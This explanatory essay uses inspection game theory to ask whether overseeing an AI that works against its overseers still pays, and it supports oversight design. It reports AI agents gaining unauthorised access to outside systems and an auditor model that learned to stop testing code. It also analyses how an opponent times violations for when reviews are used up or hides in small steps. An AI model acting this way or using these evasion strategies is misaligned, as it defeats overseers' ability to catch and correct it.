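# Does overseeing an AI system still help once the system is working against its overseers?

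## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Oversight of an AI system is any checking of its conduct by someone who can act on the findings. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists forms of oversight at different stages: auditing a model for worrying behaviour before release, monitoring its activity during operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. The ability to act is essential to oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes it, as "causal power" over the system, among four requirements for an effective overseer taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The other three are access to what is going on, self-control and fitting intentions.

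Much of the usual argument for oversight concerns systems that sometimes go wrong. A harder case is a system that is strategically opposed to its overseers, meaning that its goals conflict with theirs and it chooses when and how to act based on how they watch it. Some people conclude that overseeing such a system is pointless, because it will misbehave only when it expects to get away with it. Game theorists have studied this problem outside AI since the early 1960s. The first models dealt with inspecting a nuclear test ban, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996).

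In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes similar incidents with agents from Anthropic and Google. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Outside evaluators now examine developers' own accounts of the danger, as in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

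### Opposed, mistaken or careless

A harmful act alone is not evidence that an AI system is working against its overseers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Those facts are consistent with the models being wrong about where they were.

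The difference matters because it affects what an overseer can infer from a sample. A mistaken or careless system errs about as often whether or not anyone is looking, so an overseer who checks a tenth of its work learns something about the rest. That inference fails for an opposed system, because its conduct under inspection may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. The evidence may also be unreliable. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it did.

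Arms control officials have long disliked the assumption that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus (2004) reports this complaint in *Applications of Inspection Games* and answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. The assumption is a way of testing an inspection scheme, not an accusation. The same is true of assuming that an AI system might work against its overseers when its developers cannot confirm its goals.

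*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of crime to language models. In its terms, a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable. A model can then "choose" misconduct as a calculating offender would, without calculating anything, because training rewarded the misconduct that the checks missed. A model that does reason about its overseers can respond to a new inspection scheme as soon as it learns of one, whereas a trained habit reflects past inspections and changes with further training.

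### The ticket inspector and the fare dodger

Ticket inspection on a train, an example Avenhaus works out in full, illustrates the basic ideas of game theory. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1. (The figures are illustrative, but the structure is his.) The inspector either checks or does not, and the passenger either pays or does not. Each combination gives each side a payoff, which is what that side ends up with.

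| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Company +€2, passenger −€3 | Company +€59, passenger −€60 |
| No check | Company +€3, passenger −€3 | Company €0, passenger €0 |

A side's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other side does. If the inspector always checks, the passenger's best response is to pay. But if the passenger always pays, each check wastes a euro, and the inspector's best response is to stop checking. Once the checks stop, the passenger does better by not paying, which makes checks worthwhile again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable.

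Both sides can resolve this by randomising. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with set probabilities, and an equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own. In this game's equilibrium, the inspector checks one passenger in twenty. A dodger then expects to pay a twentieth of the €60 fine, which is €3, the same as the fare, so the passenger has no reason to prefer dodging or paying. The passenger dodges on one trip in sixty, so the average check brings in €1 in fines, which just covers its cost. In general, the checking rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the dodging rate is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Some dodging remains, but a passenger who would never pay if there were no inspectors pays on 59 trips out of 60 when they check five percent of trips.

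A game is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses. The ticket game would be zero-sum if checks were free, since every euro that leaves the passenger would reach the company. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) models fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro as a zero-sum game with a fixed number of patrols. Avenhaus's model of an arms control treaty is not zero-sum, because a detected violation leaves both sides worse off than compliance would have. Both sides therefore want to avoid that outcome, even though they want different things.

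Avenhaus also compared the ticket model with Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines recovered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Inspectors checked passengers at close to the rate the formula gives, and the model implies that fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. One reason he gives for the gap is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

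### Four versions of the claim

The most common argument against overseeing an opposed system is that it will act like those habitual fare dodgers, breaking the rules only when nobody is watching, so checks will find nothing. The strength of this argument depends on what the system knows. A rider who can spot the inspector takes no risk, while one who knows only the odds of inspection has to gamble on every trip. Yin and colleagues designed their Los Angeles patrol schedules to be unpredictable, because riders would notice and exploit any pattern, and human schedulers are bad at avoiding patterns. The argument also implies that the system behaves well when watched. If overseers can cover the occasions that matter most, or leave the system unsure which occasions they cover, they get good conduct on those occasions whatever the motive.

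Another version of the claim holds that the AI is too capable for its overseers to catch, however often they check, because they cannot tell its bad actions from acceptable ones. Whether this is true depends on the particular overseers and the particular AI, so the answer can change over time. In a personal comment on *Loss of Oversight*, its lead author, Taylor, judges that overseers can usually catch today's AIs deliberately doing bad things. He adds that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming, mainly because models are getting generally better at subversion and at understanding their own situation.

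Another argument is that no penalty matters to the opponent. The fine works on passengers because they mind losing €60. An AI system may not mind shutdown or retraining, or it may expect so much from success that no available loss outweighs it. In Avenhaus's treaty model, the violator stays honest if the chance of detection exceeds the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. If the penalty is zero, the fraction equals one, so anything less than certain detection fails to deter. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a situation in which humans either trust a highly capable AI or act against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI does at least as well by confrontation as without it, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists. That result takes the value of confrontation as given,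 but oversight that makes confrontation less likely to succeed lowers its value, even to an opponent that doesn't fear punishment.

The remaining version of the claim is that oversight does harm by creating false assurance. Checks that would have missed a violation still produce clean reports, and people who trust those reports take risks they would otherwise have avoided. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* gives a reason to take this seriously: many of the properties that make oversight work are not routinely tracked, so some of them could be lost without anyone noticing. A developer might keep citing its monitors for months after they had stopped being effective.

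Evidence against one version can leave another standing. A system that its overseers catch easily may still be indifferent to every penalty they have.

### Comparing harm with and without oversight

To call oversight "pointless" is to compare having it with not having it, so the test must make the same comparison. Let H₀ be the expected harm without oversight, meaning the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Let H₁ be the expected harm with oversight, and C the burden of overseeing, which includes staff, computing, delay and false alarms. Oversight is worth having, even if it is imperfect, when H₀ − H₁ − C is greater than zero.

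Suppose a company runs an AI agent with wide access to its systems, and each year there is a 10% chance that the agent attempts something that would do $1 billion of damage. Without oversight the attempt succeeds, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A monitoring programme that costs $5 million a year and stops four in ten attempts would reduce the expected harm to $60 million, for a net benefit of $35 million a year. This benefit doesn't depend on deterrence, since the agent is as likely to try as before.

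The programme passes the test easily, but it still leaves a 6% chance of disaster every year. Over ten years that compounds to about 46%, compared with about 65% without monitoring. A company could reasonably decide that the monitoring is well worth having and also that it should not run the agent at all.

The gap between a useful check and a tolerable risk also appears in work on agreements between countries to restrain AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how much monitoring would deter a country from breaking such an agreement to gain a head start. If monitors have twelve months to find the breach, a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, or roughly one finding every two and a half years, is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, monitoring would have to be nearly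 eight times as intense to hold that figure to 5%. So a scheme that deters a rational opponent may be weak protection against one that misjudges the odds or wants the prize more than the overseer assumed.

False assurance affects the same sum through H₁, because people change what they do once they have a monitor. If the company responds to a year of clean reports by giving its agent access to systems where the damage would be $2 billion, the expected harm with monitoring becomes $120 million, which is more than the original $100 million. Monitoring breaks even in this example if the stakes rise by about 58%. Whether real overseers take on that much extra risk is an empirical question whose answer can't be inferred from the monitor's quality. The wider access may bring benefits that count in favor of running the agent, but they don't show that the monitor made it safer.

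### Deterring, detecting and buying time

Oversight can lower expected harm in three ways, which Avenhaus describes as an inspector's aims. The inspector tries to deter the violation and, failing that, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Early detection leaves time for a response that prevents or limits the harm.

Oversight can deter violations without ever catching one. If passengers believe that fare checks are frequent enough, they all pay and the inspectors catch nobody. An empty record is therefore hard to interpret, because an opponent too capable to catch would leave the same record. Deterrence can even work without real inspections if the opponent believes they happen, but this is unreliable against an opponent that tests its beliefs.

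Detection can help even when it doesn't deter. If a system ignores penalties or wrongly expects to escape notice, an overseer who catches it can still halt the act, withdraw the system's access or retrain it. Detection can also come too late for any of that. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment dated from January 2026, but the company's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and Anthropic found it only in August. By then the company could still notify those affected and search more widely, but it could not undo the access.

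Time is the easiest of the three to overlook. Avenhaus isolates it in a model where a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to uncover any violation, so extra inspections during the year don't raise the chance of eventual detection. They still help because they can catch a violation sooner, and the inspector's loss grows with every week it runs. An overseer can also gain time without detecting anything, if the opponent has to work slowly or in small steps to stay hidden. The violation then takes longer to complete, and in the meantime the overseer may improve the checks or reduce what the opponent could damage.

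## A single inspection: what game theory predicts and what experiments found

The fare dodger and the ticket inspector play one version of a general game between an opponent and an overseer. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) defines the game with four quantities. The opponent gains g from a violation but loses p as punishment if the overseer inspects. The overseer loses k by inspecting and gains r if the inspection finds a violation. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and an inspection always detects a violation if there is one.

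| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent violates | Opponent g − p, overseer r − k | Opponent g, overseer 0 |
| Opponent complies | Opponent 0, overseer −k | Opponent 0, overseer 0 |

The punishment is larger than the opponent's gain from a violation, because otherwise the opponent would violate even under constant inspection. The overseer's reward for catching a violation is also larger than what it gives up to inspect, or it would never inspect.

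### How the two rates come about

As in the ticket game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the opponent violates, the overseer gains r − k by inspecting. But if the overseer inspects, the opponent loses p − g by violating, so it complies. The overseer then loses k on each inspection and stops inspecting, so the opponent gains from violating again.

Let c be the probability that the overseer inspects and s the probability that the opponent violates. A violation is worth g − cp on average and compliance is worth 0, so the opponent always violates if c is below g/p, never violates if c is above it, and is indifferent if c = g/p. An inspection is worth sr − k on average, so the overseer is indifferent only when s = k/r. These two rates form the equilibrium. Each side's rate depends entirely on the other side's payoffs, because it must make the other side indifferent.

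If nobody inspects, the opponent breaks the rules every time. Inspection reduces the violation rate to k/r, even against the kind of opponent that is supposed to make oversight pointless, one that has no scruples, knows the odds and breaks the rules whenever that pays. As with the fare dodgers, inspection works only if the opponent can't tell which acts an inspection will cover.

How low k/r is depends on what a catch is worth to whoever decides on inspections, and harm to anyone else isn't counted. Suppose an audit costs $2,000 and a catch averts $1 million of damage. If the overseer would bear that damage, k/r is 0.2%. If the auditing team instead pays for audits from its own budget and gets credit worth only $10,000 for a catch, k/r is 20%.

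### Whether harsher penalties help

The equilibrium violation rate, k/r, does not depend on the punishment p. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that under a wide variety of conditions, a harsher penalty does not change the equilibrium crime rate but reduces how often the police enforce the law. A harsher penalty makes crime less attractive at first, but the police then find less to catch and cut back enforcement until crime is as attractive as before. Tsebelis argued that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police, which here means making inspections cheaper or catches more rewarding. He reached the same result in *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) with two other models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two strategies.

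In the ticket game, doubling the fine would halve the rate of dodging, which seems to contradict him. This happens because the company keeps the fine, so a larger fine also raises its reward for catching a dodger. The paradox holds only when the penalty hurts the opponent without benefiting the overseer. If shutting down a misbehaving AI system is a penalty at all, it is one of this kind, since the overseer also loses a useful system.

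Economists had a simpler and more optimistic model. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when its expected value exceeds that of their other options. The number of offences falls if either the chance of conviction or the punishment rises. Risk-neutral offenders respond only to the product of the two, and since catching people is expensive, society does best with a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so severely but convicted so few.

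In Becker's model, society sets the chance of conviction, and it stays fixed when crime falls, whereas in Tsebelis's the police keep reconsidering whether the next inspection is worth the effort. Either could describe the oversight of an AI system. A program that automatically reviews a fixed share of the system's work, regardless of past findings, is close to Becker's model, while a company that trims its audit team after a year of clean reports is close to Tsebelis's. An overseer who can commit in advance to an inspection rate above g/p gets Becker's result even against a perfectly strategic opponent.

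Field data haven't settled whether harsher punishment reduces crime. Becker cited estimates for seven felonies in which both the chance of conviction and the punishment reduced crime, with the chance usually having the larger effect. In 2009, Rauhut and Junker cited studies that found an effect of punishment, others that found none, and a 2003 review by Doob and Webster with "accepting the null hypothesis" in its title. Null results fit Tsebelis's model, but they would also appear if offenders didn't know or think about the sentences they faced.

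William Bianco objected in 1990 that overseers and opponents usually meet more than once. They could then reach a tacit deal in which the opponent follows the rules and the overseer doesn't inspect, which saves both of them money. Harsher punishments would make such a deal easier to sustain, so they would reduce crime after all. Rauhut and Junker consider this plausible only in small towns with few police officers and inhabitants. A developer and the one model it has deployed everywhere may be closer to that case. But the deal also requires the overseer to find out when the opponent breaks it, and an overseer who has stopped inspecting may never find out.

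### When catching a violation also stops it

A thief in the table above keeps the loot and pays a fine. Often, though, an overseer who catches an attempt also prevents it from succeeding. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, models a violation that fails if the inspector catches it and costs the violator b times what success would have brought. This b is the penalty factor. If c is now the probability of catching an attempt, a violation is worth

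(1 − c)g − cbg = g[1 − c(1 + b)]

on average. It is worth less than compliance only if c is greater than 1/(1 + b). This is the earlier threshold g/p in another form, because the earlier table leaves a caught violator with g − p, and setting that equal to −bg gives p = (1 + b)g. In the ticket example, a dodger hopes to save €3 and ends up €57 worse off if an inspector comes, so b is 19 and the threshold is one in twenty.

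At b = 1, a caught violator loses as much as it hoped to gain, and the overseer can deter it only by catching more than half of all attempts. At b = 0, a caught violator loses nothing, so only certain detection deters it, as in Avenhaus's treaty model, but the overseer still stops a share c of the attempts.

The penalty factor b can also be negative, meaning the violator gains even when the overseer catches the violation. For example, a burglar interrupted by the police may still escape with half of what he came to steal. For him b is −0.5, so the formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. Von Stengel allows any b above −1. At −1, a caught violation would benefit the violator as much as a successful one, so catching it would achieve nothing.

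| Penalty factor | Catch probability needed to deter | What the opponent does if c is 60% | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (the fare dodger) | 5% | Complies | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | Complies | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | Violates | 60% |
| −0.5 (the burglar) | None is enough | Violates | 30% |

(The last column assumes that harm is proportional to what the violator gets away with.)

Between the second and third rows, the benefit of oversight drops from complete to partial, and the penalty paradox disappears. An opponent with nothing to lose attempts the violation every time, so inspecting is always worthwhile and the overseer has no reason to cut back. This outcome is stable, although it is unpleasant and uses a lot of resources.

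These thresholds refer to the chance of catching a violation, which may be much lower than the chance of inspecting. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that when verdicts are unreliable, the required inspection rate is the original threshold divided by the difference between how often the judge condemns bad conduct and how often it condemns good conduct. False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish compliance too. When b = 1, a perfect judge would have to inspect half of all cases. A judge that condemns 80% of bad conduct and 20% of good conduct would have to inspect 83%. For a judge that condemns 70% and 30%, the required rate is 125%, so even inspecting every case wouldn't deter this opponent.

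### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

Rauhut and Junker tested the equilibrium on 196 people in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz, so later thefts took money they had worked for. Half then became inspectors and half potential thieves for 30 rounds. In each round the computer put them in new groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and one inspector for each. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and gained 10 for catching a thief.

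The punishment was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. About half of the participants faced the mild punishment first, and the rest faced the severe one first, which separates the effect of the punishment from that of experience. The equilibrium theft rate is 5/10, or 50%, under both punishments. The equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6, or 83%, under the mild punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under the severe one.

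| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild punishment, first half | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Mild punishment, second half | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Severe punishment, first half | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Severe punishment, second half | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the rounds. Across 5,880 decisions, the severe punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would expect, but much less than the equilibrium predicts. It reduced theft more than it reduced inspection, even though the equilibrium predicts no reduction in theft.

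Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. They support this with a simulation in which agents estimate how often the other side has stolen or inspected, then respond to that estimate with varying amounts of random noise in their decisions. Without noise, theft and inspection swing widely, but their averages match the equilibrium and punishment has no effect on theft. As the noise increases, punishment begins to deter theft. The simulation resembles the human data best when noise makes up about half of each decision.

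The results support a narrower conclusion, that punishment was less effective because the thieves were imperfect strategists. Under the mild punishment, inspectors checked a little over half the time, so a theft earned about 5 − 0.55 × 6 = 1.7 points on average. Under the severe punishment, they checked about 40% of the time, and a theft lost about 5 points on average. A perfect strategist facing those inspectors would have stolen in every round under the mild punishment and in none under the severe one. The real thieves shifted in that direction, but only part of the way.

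The severe punishment worked because the inspectors were imperfect strategists. They kept checking at roughly twice the predicted rate, even though the average check lost them money in the second half of the experiment. Better strategists would have stopped, and theft would then have become profitable again.

A more strategic opponent doesn't defeat deterrence in this game unless the overseer also starts chasing its own short-term payoff. If the overseer keeps inspecting at a steady rate, a better strategist is easier to deter than a person when that rate is above the threshold, but much harder to deter when it is below. The people in Leipzig refrained from stealing about a third of the time even when theft was profitable, and an overseer can't count on a perfect strategist to show the same restraint.

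The experiment's design limits how much the simulations can explain. Because an inspection cost half as much as a catch earned, the equilibrium theft rate was 50%, the same rate people would produce by tossing coins. This makes it hard to tell good strategy from noise that pulls behaviour towards 50%. The authors also acknowledge that the kind of noise they chose drives the simulation's results.

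In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) changed the inspectors' incentives instead, in an experiment with 200 participants. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as k/r predicts. They also increased inspection, which should have stayed the same in equilibrium. In both experiments, people responded partly to the other side's incentives, but they responded to their own more than the theory predicts.

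Even if the penalty paradox held perfectly, so that a harsher penalty prevented no additional theft, it would still be useful because it would reduce the cost of inspection. At equilibrium with the Leipzig figures, each potential thief steals every round if there are no inspectors, and the victim loses 10 points. With inspectors, the average loss falls to 5 points under either punishment, but inspection costs 4.2 points a round under the mild punishment and 1 point under the severe one. Counting only victims' losses and inspection costs, the net benefit of oversight is therefore 0.8 points a round under the mild punishment and 4 under the severe one.

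### Chimpanzees and language models

If strategic skill on both sides brings behaviour closer to equilibrium, players who adapt well to each other should play close to it. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees, each a mother and her child, play three touch-screen games for food. Each player chose left or right, and one won if their choices matched while the other won if they differed. The payoffs of the player trying to match changed from game to game, but in equilibrium only the other player's behaviour should change, with that player choosing right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time in the three games. The chimpanzees in that role chose right 50%, 73% and 79% of the time.

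The last of these was an inspection game, which two groups of people in Japan and Guinea also played. The chimpanzees' choice rates differed from equilibrium by 2 percentage points on average, and the people's by 13. This difference between chimpanzees and people remained when the researchers compared only the first 400 trials. The chimpanzees also adjusted more strongly to their opponent's recent choices, although that analysis left out a quarter of their sessions, in which they showed an extreme preference for one side of the screen. These results fit the idea that the effect of punishment in Leipzig would shrink if both sides adapted faster.

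Current language models play more like the people than like the chimpanzees. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a similar matching game and raised one player's prize for a particular choice. In equilibrium, that player should still make that choice half the time, because the opponent will anticipate the temptation. At the highest prize, models that reasoned before answering made that choice in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the human experiment that Foster copied, the figure was 96%.

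If that habit carries over to inspection, a penalty that such a model tries to avoid would affect its behaviour more than Tsebelis's argument implies. But the evidence is limited, because none of the six models was its developer's strongest, the dollar prizes were imaginary, and the models weren't told to maximise their earnings. They also played each game only once, with no chance to learn, whereas the chimpanzees played hundreds of rounds.

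Foster's second finding is that AI systems acting as inspectors struggle to randomize. When he told the models to choose between two options with stated probabilities, none could do it reliably without a random number tool. Their averages could also be misleading. In one version of the game, the model Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Its overall rate was exactly 50%, but only because Foster had reversed the order half the time. An inspector that behaved this way would have the right inspection rate but be completely predictable. With a random number generator, the models matched the stated probabilities closely, but most remained exploitable in the game itself because they chose the wrong probabilities.

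### Training a model against an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues built the inspection game into the training of language models. One model, the solver, receives a programming problem and either writes code or declines to answer. A second model, the auditor, reads the code and either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the code pass. The violation is a "hallucination", in which the solver submits code that doesn't work instead of declining.

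In the mathematical version, let Ω be the extra payoff the solver gets from a bad answer and D the difference between its reward for an answer that passes and for one the auditor catches. The auditor earns R for a catch, pays A for each audit and loses F for a false alarm. The equilibrium is

audit rate = Ω/D

share of good answers = (R − A)/(R + F)

The audit rate is g/p, written with different symbols. If the auditor loses nothing from a false alarm, the share of bad answers is A/R, which is equivalent to k/r. As before, raising the solver's penalty changes only the audit rate.

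Models in training are unlikely to settle at this point. Each adjusts gradually to what the other is doing, so they can circle it, much as the noise-free agents did in the Leipzig simulation. The researchers therefore kept changing the rewards. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measured how well the pair performed on separate problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favoured sets that had recently worked well but continued to try the others.

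The solver and the auditor were both a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The share of samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best fixed-reward method ended at 59.8%, so the final rate was 52% lower in relative terms. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the rate was 56.8%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward methods, a relative reduction of 32%.

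Much of the gain came from the trained solver declining to answer problems it tended to get wrong. When the researchers forced it to attempt those problems, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. But on the separate problem set, it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward model did. The researchers ran each training method only once, so some of the difference between methods may be chance.

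Partway through training in one of the fixed-reward runs, the auditor was letting code pass without a test 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the mechanism in the theory, in which auditing stops being worthwhile for the auditor as the solver improves. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The fixed rewards also deducted 2 points for a malformed test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for declining to test bad code, so an auditor can learn not to test however much bad code there is.

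The solver in this experiment had no goal that conflicted with the auditor's and didn't reason about when an audit was likely, so it was not a strategic opponent. Training made bad answers less probable, and that change persisted regardless of who was checking. When the researchers paired the final solver with the untrained auditor, the pair still performed far better than the two untrained models. A strategic opponent that learned it was facing the weaker auditor could have gone back to its old behaviour.

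The same paper proposes a remedy for auditors that stop checking, though the researchers haven't tested it. A separate judge would review everything the auditor flags, plus a random sample of what it lets pass, and neither model would know which answers were in the sample. An auditor that stayed silent would be penalised for the errors the judge found. Random sampling gives each bad answer the judge can recognise some chance of being exposed, but the solver's penalty still has to be large enough for that risk to outweigh what the solver gains from the answer.

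## Few inspections over many occasions, and the value of announcing the odds

Most overseers have many occasions to cover and can carry out only a few thorough inspections. If the opponent sees each inspection as it happens, it can behave well until the overseer has used them all, then break the rules.

Dresher (1962) studied this problem for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis retell the game in *On the Inspection Game* with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows how many inspections the inspector has and learns of each one as it happens.

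The game lasts n periods, and the overseer has m inspections. The opponent may violate once, in any period, or not at all. If the violation succeeds, the opponent gains 1 and the overseer loses 1. An inspection in the same period always catches the violation. The opponent then loses b, the penalty factor, and the game ends. In the simplest version the game is zero-sum, so the overseer gains b from a catch. Once the overseer has as many inspections left as there are periods, it can inspect every period, and the opponent complies.

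### Two periods and one inspection

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The table shows what the opponent gains, depending on what each side does in the first period.

| | Opponent violates now | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects now | −b | 1 |
| Overseer saves the inspection | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent waits in the first period. If the overseer inspects then, it has no inspection left for the second period, so the opponent violates in that period and gains 1. If the overseer saves its inspection, the opponent knows that the second period will be inspected and complies.

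Let p be the probability that the overseer inspects in the first period. The opponent's expected gain is (1 − p) − bp from violating at once and p from waiting. These are equal when p = 1/(2 + b), which makes the expected gain 1/(2 + b) as well. With b = 1, the gain is 1/3, compared with 1 without inspection.

The probability that the opponent violates in the first period is also 1/(2 + b). With b = 1, a violation succeeds in four ninths of games and is caught in one ninth, and the opponent complies throughout in the other four ninths. The overseer's expected loss is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, because the zero-sum version counts a catch as a gain for the overseer.

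### Four periods

Longer games can be solved in the same way, since each period leads to a shorter game whose value is already known. Von Stengel found a formula for the result. For a single intended violation, the overseer's expected loss is

C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For two periods and one inspection, the top is 1 and the bottom is b + 2, as above. For four periods and two inspections with b = 1, the top is 3 and the bottom is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, so the loss is 0.27.

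Suppose an AI agent gets access to a sensitive system once a quarter, and the company running the agent can carry out between zero and four full reviews a year.

| Reviews | Loss if b = 0 | Loss if b = 1 | Chance of a review in the first quarter, b = 0 | Same, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 75% | 47% |
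| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When b is 0, reviews work only by stopping violations, and each one removes a quarter of the loss. The difference between the two loss columns is the penalty's added effect, which is zero without reviews, 0.15 with one, 0.23 with two and 0.18 with three. Two reviews with a penalty reduce the loss almost as much as three without a penalty. With the fare dodger's penalty factor of 19, one review would reduce the loss to 0.13 and two would reduce it to below 0.01.

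A penalty also changes when the overseer should inspect. With one review and b = 1, the company should hold the review in each of the first three quarters with probability 20% and in the last with probability 40%. A last-quarter review never catches a violation, because an agent that has seen no review by then knows one is coming and doesn't violate. The agent then loses only the gain it would have made, whereas an agent caught earlier also incurs the penalty. The last quarter therefore needs twice the probability to make waiting until then as unattractive as violating earlier.

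Part of the loss arises because the opponent can count the reviews. If it couldn't see them, the company could randomly choose which quarters to review beforehand, and any violation would face the same chance m/n of detection. With b = 1, the opponent's expected gain would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 with one review and from 0.27 to zero with two. With b = 0, counting doesn't help the opponent, and Ferguson and Melolidakis note that both players can ignore what they learn along the way.

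### Violations the overseer never hears about

An overseer usually doesn't know what happened in the periods it didn't inspect, so it can't tell whether the opponent has already succeeded. In von Stengel's model, the opponent can commit several violations, with different rewards, until the overseer catches it. The last violation might bring the highest reward, for example when a state has diverted enough nuclear material for a bomb. Von Stengel showed that if the penalty for each violation is the same multiple of its reward, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the opponent plans or has completed, so the overseer doesn't need to know.

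The loss does change. With four periods and b = 1, an opponent that violates as often as it can gains 1.2 against one inspection, twice what it would gain from a single violation. Against two inspections it gains 0.36 instead of 0.27, and against three it gains the same amount either way.

The schedule would be very different if the game continued after a catch. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm with truckloads of toxic waste, which it can dump in the river at a rate of one a day or dispose of legally at a cost. If there are 20 truckloads, 20 days and one inspection, and legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with an equivalent penalty, the probability for the first of 20 periods is 1/21. Dresher's opponent has only one violation and can save it until the inspection has been used, whereas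 the firm decides about a new truckload every day and so gains nothing by waiting.

### Binding the overseer to a schedule

In the model so far, the overseer gains from catching a violation. In practice, as in Avenhaus's treaty model, a caught violation usually hurts both sides. Suppose the overseer loses 0.5 from a caught violation, half as much as from a successful one, and b is still 1.

In the two-period game, the overseer still inspects in the first period with probability one third, because its schedule depends on the opponent's payoffs, which haven't changed. But catching a violation is now less attractive to the overseer, so the opponent can violate more often before an inspection becomes clearly worthwhile, and it violates in the first period with probability two thirds, up from one third. The overseer's expected loss rises to two thirds, while the opponent's expected gain stays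 at one third.

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) proposed that the inspector announce its random strategy in advance. If the overseer commits to inspecting in the first period with probability one third, the opponent gains a third on average whether it violates at once or waits. A slightly higher probability would make waiting strictly better, so the opponent waits and violates in the second period only if the overseer has used up its inspection. The overseer's loss falls from two thirds to one third, although it inspects as often as before.

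Only the overseer can announce its odds, because the opponent has promised to follow the rules and can't openly threaten to break them with some probability. The opponent must also be able to check the overseer's odds, so von Stengel describes the overseer as using a "roulette wheel" or a similar device in each period.

The same holds over more periods. As long as any inspections remain, the opponent complies with certainty. For four periods, with b = 1 and a cost to the overseer of 0.5 for a caught violation, the losses are:

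| Inspections | Overseer's loss without commitment | Overseer's loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

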